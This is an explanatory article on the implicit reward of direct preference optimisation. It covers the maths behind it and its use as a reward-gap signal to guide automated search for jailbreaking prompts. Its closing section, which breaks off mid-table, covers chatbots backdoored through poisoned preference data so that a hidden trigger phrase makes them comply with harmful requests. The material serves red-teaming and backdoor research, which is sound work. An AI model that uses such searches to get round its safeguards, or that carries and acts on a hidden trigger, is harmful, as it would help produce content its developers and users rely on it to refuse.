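# The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation and its use as a signal in adversarial prompt search

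## How preference training defines a reward inside a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method for the same job. RLHF needs a separate scorer to rate the quality of answers, but DPO doesn't, because training leaves a score inside the language model itself. This score, called the implicit reward, is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the model from which training started. Anyone who can run both models can compute it for any prompt and answer.

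Before and after a model's release, testers look for prompts on which it fails to behave as intended, and they automate much of this work through adversarial prompt search. An automated search needs a quantity that shows whether one prompt is closer to causing a failure than another. The difference in implicit reward between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer could serve this purpose, but how well it does so depends on what the implicit reward measures.

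### Token probabilities, comparisons and rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people work with logarithms (natural ones here), which turn the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6.

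RLHF has three phases. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the second, they sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They record each choice as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$.

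A preference pair gives an order and no magnitudes. To get numbers out of it, developers assume something about how people choose, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

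If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. This rule is a strong assumption, because no set of rewards fits someone who usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But it lets developers build an explicit reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

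### The penalised objective and its exact solution

The third phase trains the language model to produce answers with high reward. Doing this without restraint goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers of roughly the kind on which developers fitted it, and because the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer for each prompt. So developers charge a price for moving away from the reference model, and they measure the movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

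$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the log-ratio of an answer, and the KL divergence is its average over answers drawn from the trained model. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50% while the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average, weighted by the trained model's probabilities, is 0.19. The KL divergence is never negative, even though single log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

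With $\beta>0$ as the price per unit of divergence, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

RLHF pursues this by trial and error: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the parameters. Yet if $\pi$ is free to be any distribution, the problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Each prompt can stand on its own. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

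$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

Now fold the reward into the reference model by defining a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise, written in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

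According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this kind of training "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". A policy here is a model viewed as choosing between outputs. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 over another answer multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

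The formula was known before 2023, but it was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute for a real language model.

### Solving for the reward instead of the model

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

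The first term on the right is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio; call it $\hat r(x,y)$. The second is still out of reach, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt. In that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)$$

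Everything here comes from four log-probabilities, which take one pass of each model over each answer. To train, put an adjustable model in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

It is the loss for fitting an explicit reward model with the log-ratio standing where the scorer's output used to be. Here it is on one pair of answers, with $\beta=0.1$:

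| | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −20 | −25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | −30 | −28 | −2 | −0.2 |

The reward gap is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 67%. This is different from the probability that the trained model writes A, which is $e^{-20}$, tiny as it is for almost any specific answer of some length. The reference model already made A about 20 times as probable as B, since $e^{-25}/e^{-28}=e^{3}$, but this doesn't affect the implicit reward, which measures only how much training changed each answer's probability.

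If a person did prefer A, the loss on this pair is 0.40. At the start of training it was 0.69 for every pair, because the two models were identical and all log-ratios were zero. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. This sigmoid is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 for the pair in the table, and it approaches 1 when the implicit reward of the rejected answer is far higher than that of the preferred one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

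The original DPO experiments used models of up to six billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### What comparisons leave free

Because $Z(x)$ cancels, preference comparisons determine the reward only up to a term $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Adding such a term to any reward leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, because $f(x)$ drops out of every difference. It also leaves the optimum of the penalised objective unchanged, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$. The two rewards therefore cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and the choice between them would not change the trained model.

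Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. They prove that each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)=1$ at every prompt, provided the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. A reward written as a log-ratio can therefore still represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. However, this form sets the reward's zero point separately for each prompt, regardless of how good the answers are.

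In an invented example, two prompts each have one good answer with a true reward of 0.2 and one bad answer with a true reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The prompts differ only in how often the reference model already gave the good answer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of the good answer | 90% | 10% |
| $\beta\log Z(x)$ | 0.191 | 0.049 |
| Implicit reward, good answer | 0.009 | 0.151 |
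| Implicit reward, bad answer | −0.191 | −0.049 |
| Reward gap | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The good answers to the two prompts are equally good, but the second gets an implicit reward about sixteen times that of the first. The reference model already gave the good answer nine times in ten at the first prompt, so training had little room to raise its probability. A tester who ranked prompts by the implicit reward of a single answer would therefore largely be ranking them by how likely the reference model already was to give that answer. The gap between the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem because it equals the difference in their true rewards. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 55% at any prompt.

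Explicit reward models have the same freedom, and developers often deal with it by shifting the scores to average zero. The scale of the reward, however, affects the trained model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant, at fixed $\beta$, has the same effect on the trained model as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore produce different language models. Interpreting the size of a gap in implicit reward likewise requires the $\beta$ of the training run, although the sign can be interpreted without it.

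### Scores for single tokens

Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so is its implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It is tempting to read each term as a verdict on its token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out when this is legitimate. They treat writing as a game in which every token is a move and the position $s$ is the text so far. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a position: the most a writer can expect to earn from there on, with the KL penalty deducted. For a model that is exactly optimal, the score of a token $a$ that leads from position $s$ to position $s'$ is

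$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the advantage of an action, which is the immediate reward plus the change in the value of the state. When the terms are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt alone. The prompt's value is again $\beta\log Z(x)$.

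People normally judge only finished answers, so $r(s,a)$ is zero until the end, and a token's score reflects only how much it changes the answer's prospects. The token that commits an answer to an error should get a sharply negative score. Later tokens that follow sensibly from the error should score near zero, because the error has already lowered the answer's prospects. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a Reddit post by someone who named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 at an interview and was offered 38,000. They took a correct summary of the post and changed two details, making the offer 250,000 and the job a management position. A DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained only on judgements of whole summaries, gave token scores that picked out both changes and were about the same as before elsewhere. The result is striking, but it rests on a few chosen examples, with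 no measured error rate.

The advantage reading also holds for agents, which are models that act over many turns and receive tool outputs or user messages along the way. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that these outside inputs can change a position's value independently of the model's tokens. The values then no longer cancel, so the token scores don't add up to the total reward, but each score still equals its token's advantage. To test whether the scores are useful, they had models attempt each task eight times and kept the attempt with the best score. Across four benchmarks, this raised one model's success rate from 54.7% for its average attempt to 62.1%, and another's from 33.1% to 38.8%. They chose the rule for combining token scores separately for each task, which inflates these results somewhat, but a single fixed rule also did better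 than the rival methods.

All of this assumes an exactly optimal model, and that assumption is open to a serious objection. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards over a finished answer. If the data call for a total of 0.5, a reward of 0.5 on one token and zero on the rest fits them as well as an even spread does. In practice, people use the rewards of individual tokens, which training did not constrain.

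The two positions are compatible. If training fixed the probability of every possible answer, it would also fix the token scores, because the probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that start with it. At the exact optimum, the running total for an unfinished answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's possible completions, minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. But a preference dataset contains only a handful of answers for each prompt and provides almost no direct information about other endings, so the model's behaviour on those endings comes from generalisation.

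Gao and colleagues measured the effect on mathematical reasoning. In one test, reward models had to choose the best of several finished solutions, and in the other, ProcessBench, they had to locate the faulty step in a solution. The researchers compared a reward from DPO training with one they had trained to predict, at every point in a solution, whether the solution would end correctly. This second reward also uses log-ratios, and the researchers object only to how such rewards are usually trained.

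| Base model | Reward | Choosing finished solutions (accuracy, %) | Locating the faulty step (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Trained at every point | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained at every point | 46.8 | 45.6 |

The two are close on finished solutions, but the DPO reward falls behind on single steps, by a lot in the small model and by about three points in the larger one. Part of this gap may be due to layout, because the ProcessBench solutions were formatted differently from the training data. The test can't separate the effect of unfinished answers from the effect of an unfamiliar format.

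Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, add that some token scores within an answer are less reliable than others. During DPO training, the scores fluctuated most where the reference model was unsure of the next token (the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the variance of the score was 0.86). The set of tokens with the largest scores also changed considerably between early and late training. This is a reason for testers to trust the score of a complete answer more than how that score is divided among its words.

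### Every trained model is optimal for its own implicit reward

So far the implicit reward has looked like a product of DPO. In fact the definition needs only two models. Take any trained model $\pi$ at all, define $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and put this reward into the formula for the optimum. The factor $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is just $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi(y\mid x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

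The optimum for $\hat r$ is $\pi$ itself. The argument never mentions how anyone trained the model.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, relied on this generality. Some of their models had been through RLHF, and others had only learned to imitate conversations that users had shared. They took the log-ratios between a small trained model and its small reference model, and added them to the log-probabilities of a much larger model without that training. This reproduced much of the benefit of training the large model directly, including nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy, so log-ratios carry information about what training changed, whatever the method. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use the same identity for models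 that learn from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of human preferences.

The identity describes a change in a model's behaviour in the units of a reward, but this implicit reward need not match what the trainers wanted. The identity also holds for a model fine-tuned to insult its users and for a model whose parameters have been disturbed with random noise. Each is optimal for its own implicit reward. Because this is true of every model, it is not evidence that a particular model turned out well.

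Linking the implicit reward to what people want requires further assumptions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and training reaches the exact minimum of the DPO loss, the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Real training falls short of this. A language model with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every reward, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) covers what happens when it cannot represent the true one. DPO then produces the nearest reward the model can represent, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of answers occurs in the data. That reward can reverse some of the preferences the model was meant to learn.

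There is more reason for doubt with models trained by other methods. Oh and colleagues concede that their assumption that publicly released models are close to the optimum of their training objective is "barely falsifiable", because companies seldom publish the details of their training. The true reference model is also often unavailable, and a substitute yields a different reward. They tested the effect of a substitute on a puzzle game, using a model they had trained themselves. When they scored 128 attempts at each puzzle against the true starting point, the top-scoring attempt succeeded every time. When they used the earlier base model instead, the top-scoring attempt succeeded only 4.1 percentage points more often than one picked at random.

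### Two questions from 2023

Rafailov and colleagues ended the original DPO paper with several open questions, including how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with learning from an explicit reward model. In RLHF the language model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Their first evidence was encouraging. They had models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles, and GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. But this result measures only the quality of the model's own writing. It doesn't show whether the implicit reward correctly ranks other people's answers on subjects far from the training data, which matters more to a tester.

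The other question was about over-optimisation, in which training optimises a proxy for quality so far that quality itself stops improving or falls. With an explicit reward model, this can be seen when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. In DPO the language model is itself the proxy, so it was unclear how over-optimisation would show up. Rafailov and colleagues had seen the win rate fall slightly late in training in their dialogue experiment, and they asked whether this might already be over-optimisation.

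## What the reward gap says about a prompt

The four log-probabilities in the DPO loss exist for every prompt, including prompts that no developer ever put in the training data. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, used this to score prompts. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.) They start from a prompt $x$ and two answers to it, an acceptable one $y^+$ and an unacceptable one $y^-$. The reward gap is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two:

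$$\Delta(x)=\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

If the gap is below zero, the worse answer has the higher implicit reward, and the model is misspecified at $x$. Xie and colleagues also treat a gap close to zero as a warning sign. They call it the gap "of a prompt", which simplifies slightly, because the gap also depends on the two answers. For the same prompt, the gap between a refusal and a detailed harmful answer may be large while the gap between that refusal and a vague harmful answer is small. Comparing gaps across prompts therefore only makes sense if the tester picks the answers by the same rule each time.

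Xie and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. An outside tester has little choice but to do the same. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that the size of a log-ratio reflects the training reward divided by $\beta$, and that neither number can be recovered from the two models alone. At $\beta=1$, a gap of 5 means that training multiplied the odds in favour of the acceptable answer by $e^5$, or about 148. The share of people predicted to prefer that answer depends on the $\beta$ used in training. If the developers used $\beta=0.1$, the difference in reward is 0.5 and the predicted share is 62%, rather than the 99% given by $\sigma(5)$. Gaps below are at $\beta=1$ unless another value is given.

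### From the gap to the odds

The definition mixes the trained model's preference between the two answers with the reference model's. Regrouping the four terms separates them:

$$\frac{\Delta(x)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Turning both fractions upside down and moving one term across gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi(y^+\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\Delta(x)}{\beta}$$

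The log-odds of the unacceptable answer under the trained model equal its log-odds under the reference model minus the gap. This identity holds exactly for any two models that give both answers nonzero probability.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove a version of this result for preferences collected from raters. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the acceptable answer, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training reaches its exact optimum, then the trained model's odds in favour of the acceptable answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by about 58, which is a gap of about 4.

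Four invented cases show how the two terms combine.

| Case | Log reference odds | Reward gap | Log-odds after training | Odds of the unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0.007 |
| B | 0 | −1 | +1 | 2.7 |
| C | +7 | +5 | +2 | 7.4 |
| D | −8 | −1 | −7 | 0.0009 |

In A and B the reference model gives both answers the same probability, so the reward gap alone determines which is more likely after training. Training made the unacceptable answer rare in A and the more likely of the two in B. In C the reference model made the unacceptable answer about 1,100 times as probable as the acceptable one. Training cut this ratio by a factor of 148, exactly as much as in A, but the unacceptable answer is still seven times as probable. In D training nearly tripled the odds of the unacceptable answer, but they started so low that the increase hardly matters.

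So a negative gap is neither necessary for bad behaviour, as C shows, nor sufficient, as D shows. The unacceptable answer is more likely whenever the gap is smaller than the log reference odds. That threshold is zero only if the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability.

These odds also compare only two particular texts, and a tester usually wants to know more than that. If the acceptable answer in B has a probability of $e^{-40}$, the unacceptable one is 2.7 times as likely, but neither will appear in practice. The identity also holds for groups of answers, such as all refusals and all answers that comply, if the summed probability of each group replaces the single probabilities. Those sums cover far too many texts to compute, so a tester would have to estimate them by sampling from both models.

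### What the subtraction removes

The simplest alternative to the gap is the probability of one unacceptable answer under the trained model. It needs no reference model and no second answer. Its weakness is that it lumps together what training did and what the reference model would have written anyway. Here are the log-probabilities for two more invented prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
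| Unacceptable answer, trained model | −12 | −12 |
| Acceptable answer, trained model | −4 | −4 |
| Unacceptable answer, reference model | −6 | −13 |
| Acceptable answer, reference model | −8 | −5 |
| Log reference odds | +2 | −8 |
| Reward gap | 10 | 0 |

The trained model gives both answers the same probabilities at the two prompts, so the prompts would seem equally safe to anyone who looked only at that model. But at Prompt 1, training turned a mild preference for the unacceptable answer into a strong preference for the acceptable one. At Prompt 2, training didn't change the balance between the two answers, so the good behaviour there is inherited from the reference model. If some rewording of Prompt 2 raised the reference odds while the gap stayed at zero, the trained model's odds would rise by the same amount.

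Subtracting the reference model's log-probability isolates what fine-tuning changed, as an example from Mitchell and colleagues shows. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small pretrained model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two candidate cities. After fine-tuning, it favours places but still can't reliably choose between the cities. The log-ratio therefore favours places over years and adds almost nothing about which place is right. Combined with a large pretrained model that had the correct facts but didn't follow the question, it produced the right city. Fine-tuning had taught the small model to answer the question asked, and the subtraction separated this from the model's unreliable knowledge of the birthplace.

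Comparing prompts also requires the second answer, because the zero point of the implicit reward varies from prompt to prompt. Xie and colleagues say they use the difference in reward between two answers for this reason.

### Why the gap varies from prompt to prompt

Each pair in the DPO loss pushes up the gap at its own prompt, and the loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset. Training changes the gap at those prompts only because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. Ideally, a model trained to refuse one dangerous request would also refuse a paraphrase, and often it does. But the training objective does not guarantee a positive gap at a prompt that is phrased, formatted or framed unlike anything in the data.

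Xie and colleagues name two sources of low gaps. One is noise in the preference data, which can lead the model to learn the wrong order even on prompts that training covered. The other is poor generalisation to prompts that training did not cover, where the implicit reward seems to be weak. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on varied preferences, a DPO model's implicit reward was higher for the right answer in 55% of pairs, compared with 70% for an explicit reward model.

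A search over prompts can therefore move towards regions where the gap shrinks. The gap helps guide the search because it is graded. A yes-or-no test for failure gives the same result at any two prompts where the model behaves well, whereas the gap may be 9 at one and 2 at the other. Xie and colleagues used the gap to guide an automated prompt search and found failures in several open models of the time. The gap can also be used to choose training data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes how to do this by using the gap to sort preference pairs by difficulty.

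### How much the reference odds matter in practice

Case C is common on ordinary preference data: training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, but the worse answer remains the more likely of the two.

Chen and colleagues checked how often a trained model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the models did so on fewer than 60% of pairs, and four well-known chat models scored between 40% and 42% on one validation set. They then trained models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In one run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the reward gap grew steadily on most training pairs. Yet when held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

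They trace this to the shape of the DPO loss. If the reference model favours the worse answer by log odds of $c$, the acceptable answer becomes as likely only when the loss on that pair has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $c=7$, as in case C, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.40. A gap of 5 brings it down to 0.47, which looks like decent progress in a training log, but the worse answer is still more likely. At $c=50$ the loss has to fall below 0.007. By then training barely changes the pair, because its weight in each step has dropped to about a seventy-fifth of its starting value.

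A value of 50 is not far-fetched. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the log reference odds over a preference dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and found a standard deviation of 46.69. The average correction that the reward called for, in the same units and at $\beta=0.1$, was 0.20. They calculated that even a perfectly trained model would still favour the worse answer in 45.5% of pairs. They also made the reference model worse on purpose, by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from part of the data:

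| Share of the data used to spoil the reference model | Pairs where the reference model favours the worse answer | Pairs where the ideal trained model still would |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

By this calculation, perfect training would change the order in at most 0.3% of pairs.

That is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, who also calculated what perfect training would achieve. For their four chat models, the ideal version ranked between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly at the median of the $\beta$ values they tried. The two groups used different data and models, but most of the disagreement probably comes from the assumed size of the reward. Chen and colleagues worked from the share of raters on each side and treated a unanimous vote as nearly unanimous. If that means 99%, the correction at $\beta=0.1$ is about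 46, enough to overturn the rankings of most reference models. The average correction in Yang and colleagues' data is 0.20, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a predicted preference of 50.5%. People are seldom that close to indifferent between a chosen and a rejected answer, so the figure more likely reflects the scale of the reward scores. The 45.5% depends heavily on that scale, but the spread of 46.69 doesn't, because it is measured from the reference model alone.

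Length explains some of the spread, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If each token lowers the log-probability by one unit on average, 50 extra tokens lower it by 50 units. Chen and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually the longer ones. Averaging over tokens removes this disadvantage, but *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that in almost half of the training pairs on which a DPO model had a positive gap, the worse answer still had the higher average log-probability per token.

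In these datasets, the rejected answer is often just a somewhat weaker reply to a harmless question, so a model that gives it a higher probability than the chosen answer has not failed in the sense that concerns a safety tester. The results therefore don't mean that trained models misbehave half the time. They still matter for safety testing because the reference odds can be many times larger than the gap, and a tester who reports the gap without them omits a number that may decide how the model behaves.

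### Does a misspecified reward cause the failures?

Xie and colleagues claim that the "primary cause" of a model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts is misspecified rewards, which arise while developers train the model to behave well. This is a stronger claim than that the reward gap is a useful measurement.

The identity suggests a way to check this. When a model behaves well on one prompt and fails on a related one, the log-odds of the unacceptable answer are higher on the second. This rise is the sum of the increase in the log reference odds and the decrease in the gap. From case A to case B, the log-odds rise by 6, all of it from the gap. From A to C, they rise by 7, all of it from the reference model, because the gap is 5 in both A and C. A tester would record a failure in both B and C, but only B fits the claim. If misspecification is the primary cause, the drop in the gap should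 account for most of the rise across a large and varied set of failures. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models or kinds of prompt.

Low gaps on prompts where models fail are weaker evidence than they seem that rewards play a part in the failures. The gap is calculated from the log-odds of the trained model and the reference model. If the unacceptable answer becomes more probable under the trained model and the reference odds don't change, the gap must fall. Low gaps and failures would therefore be somewhat correlated even if rewards had nothing to do with the failures.

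A more basic objection is that this explanation is partly circular. Testers compute the implicit reward from the model's behaviour, so saying that a model prefers a harmful answer because its implicit reward is higher largely means that the model has become more inclined to give that answer. Since every model is optimal for its own implicit reward, no behaviour could contradict the explanation, and so it does not explain very much.

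The objection is strongest for models trained with an explicit reward model, where two things can go wrong. The reward model may rank the answers wrongly, or it may rank them correctly but training may fail to transfer that ranking to the language model. Suppose the reward model scores the acceptable answer 0.5 higher at some prompt and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the exact optimum the gap would be 5. But if training never came near that prompt, and its side effects lowered the gap to −1, the implicit reward would be misspecified there even though the reward the developers used was right. Xie and colleagues' wording suggests that the reward function used in training is at fault, but the log-ratio alone cannot establish this, because a negative gap looks the same in both cases.

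However, the gap also depends on the reference model, so it provides information that the trained model's behaviour does not. The outputs in B and C show only that both models lean towards the unacceptable answer. The gap shows that training strengthened this tendency in B and weakened it, though not by enough, in C. The remedies would presumably differ as well. In B, developers would look for bad labels or missing examples near the prompt. In C, the model learned the preferences correctly, and developers need either stronger preference training or a better starting model.

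Experimental evidence also suggests that the change made by training can be separated from the resulting behaviour. Feng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, along with the version from before that training, and tried to use the pair to improve a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. The stronger model solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and the small trained model solved 51.3%. Training the stronger model to imitate the small trained one lowered its score to roughly 50%, but using the small pair's log-ratio as the reward raised it to 63.1%. If the log-ratio only reflected how the small model behaves, using it should also have lowered the stronger model's score.

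This experiment supports reading the log-ratio as a record of what training contributed. It does not establish the causal claim, though, because it covers successful training on problems with checkable answers and includes no prompts on which a model fails. A direct test would change the reward on purpose, keep everything else the same, and check whether failures appear where the reward is now wrong. Xie and colleagues came closest to this by using models whose preference data other researchers had poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, so the source of the failure was known in advance.

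## A test on models with a hidden trigger

The poisoned models came from a competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. They trained five chatbots of seven billion parameters on corrupted preference data, giving each its own hidden trigger phrase. Each model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when its trigger follows the request. The competitors had to find the triggers. Xie and colleagues already knew them and used the models for a simpler test of whether the reward gap reveals a trigger when it is present.

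### How often the gap falls below zero

For each prompt in a test set, Xie and colleagues had the trained model write two answers. The answer to the plain prompt counted as the acceptable one, $y^+$. The answer to the same prompt with the model's own trigger at the end counted as the unacceptable one, $y^-$. They kept this pair fixed and computed its gap with nothing added to the prompt, with the trigger of each of the other four models, and with the model's own trigger. The misspecification rate of a phrase $s$ is the share of prompts at which the gap is below zero once the phrase is there:

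$$\mathrm{MR}(s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta(x\,\Vert\,s)<0\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, $x\,\Vert\,s$ is the prompt followed by the phrase, and the bracket equals 1 if the gap is negative and 0 otherwise.

The reference model was Llama2-7b, the pretrained Meta model on which all five chatbots are based. The log-ratios therefore reflect everything the chatbots learned after pretraining, including how to answer like a chatbot.

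Averaged over the five models, the rate was about 20% with no phrase, about 40% with other models' triggers and nearly 99% with the model's own. The individual figures that Xie and colleagues give put the last average slightly lower, at 97.9%:

| Model | Own trigger | Other models' triggers, average | Other models' triggers, lowest to highest |
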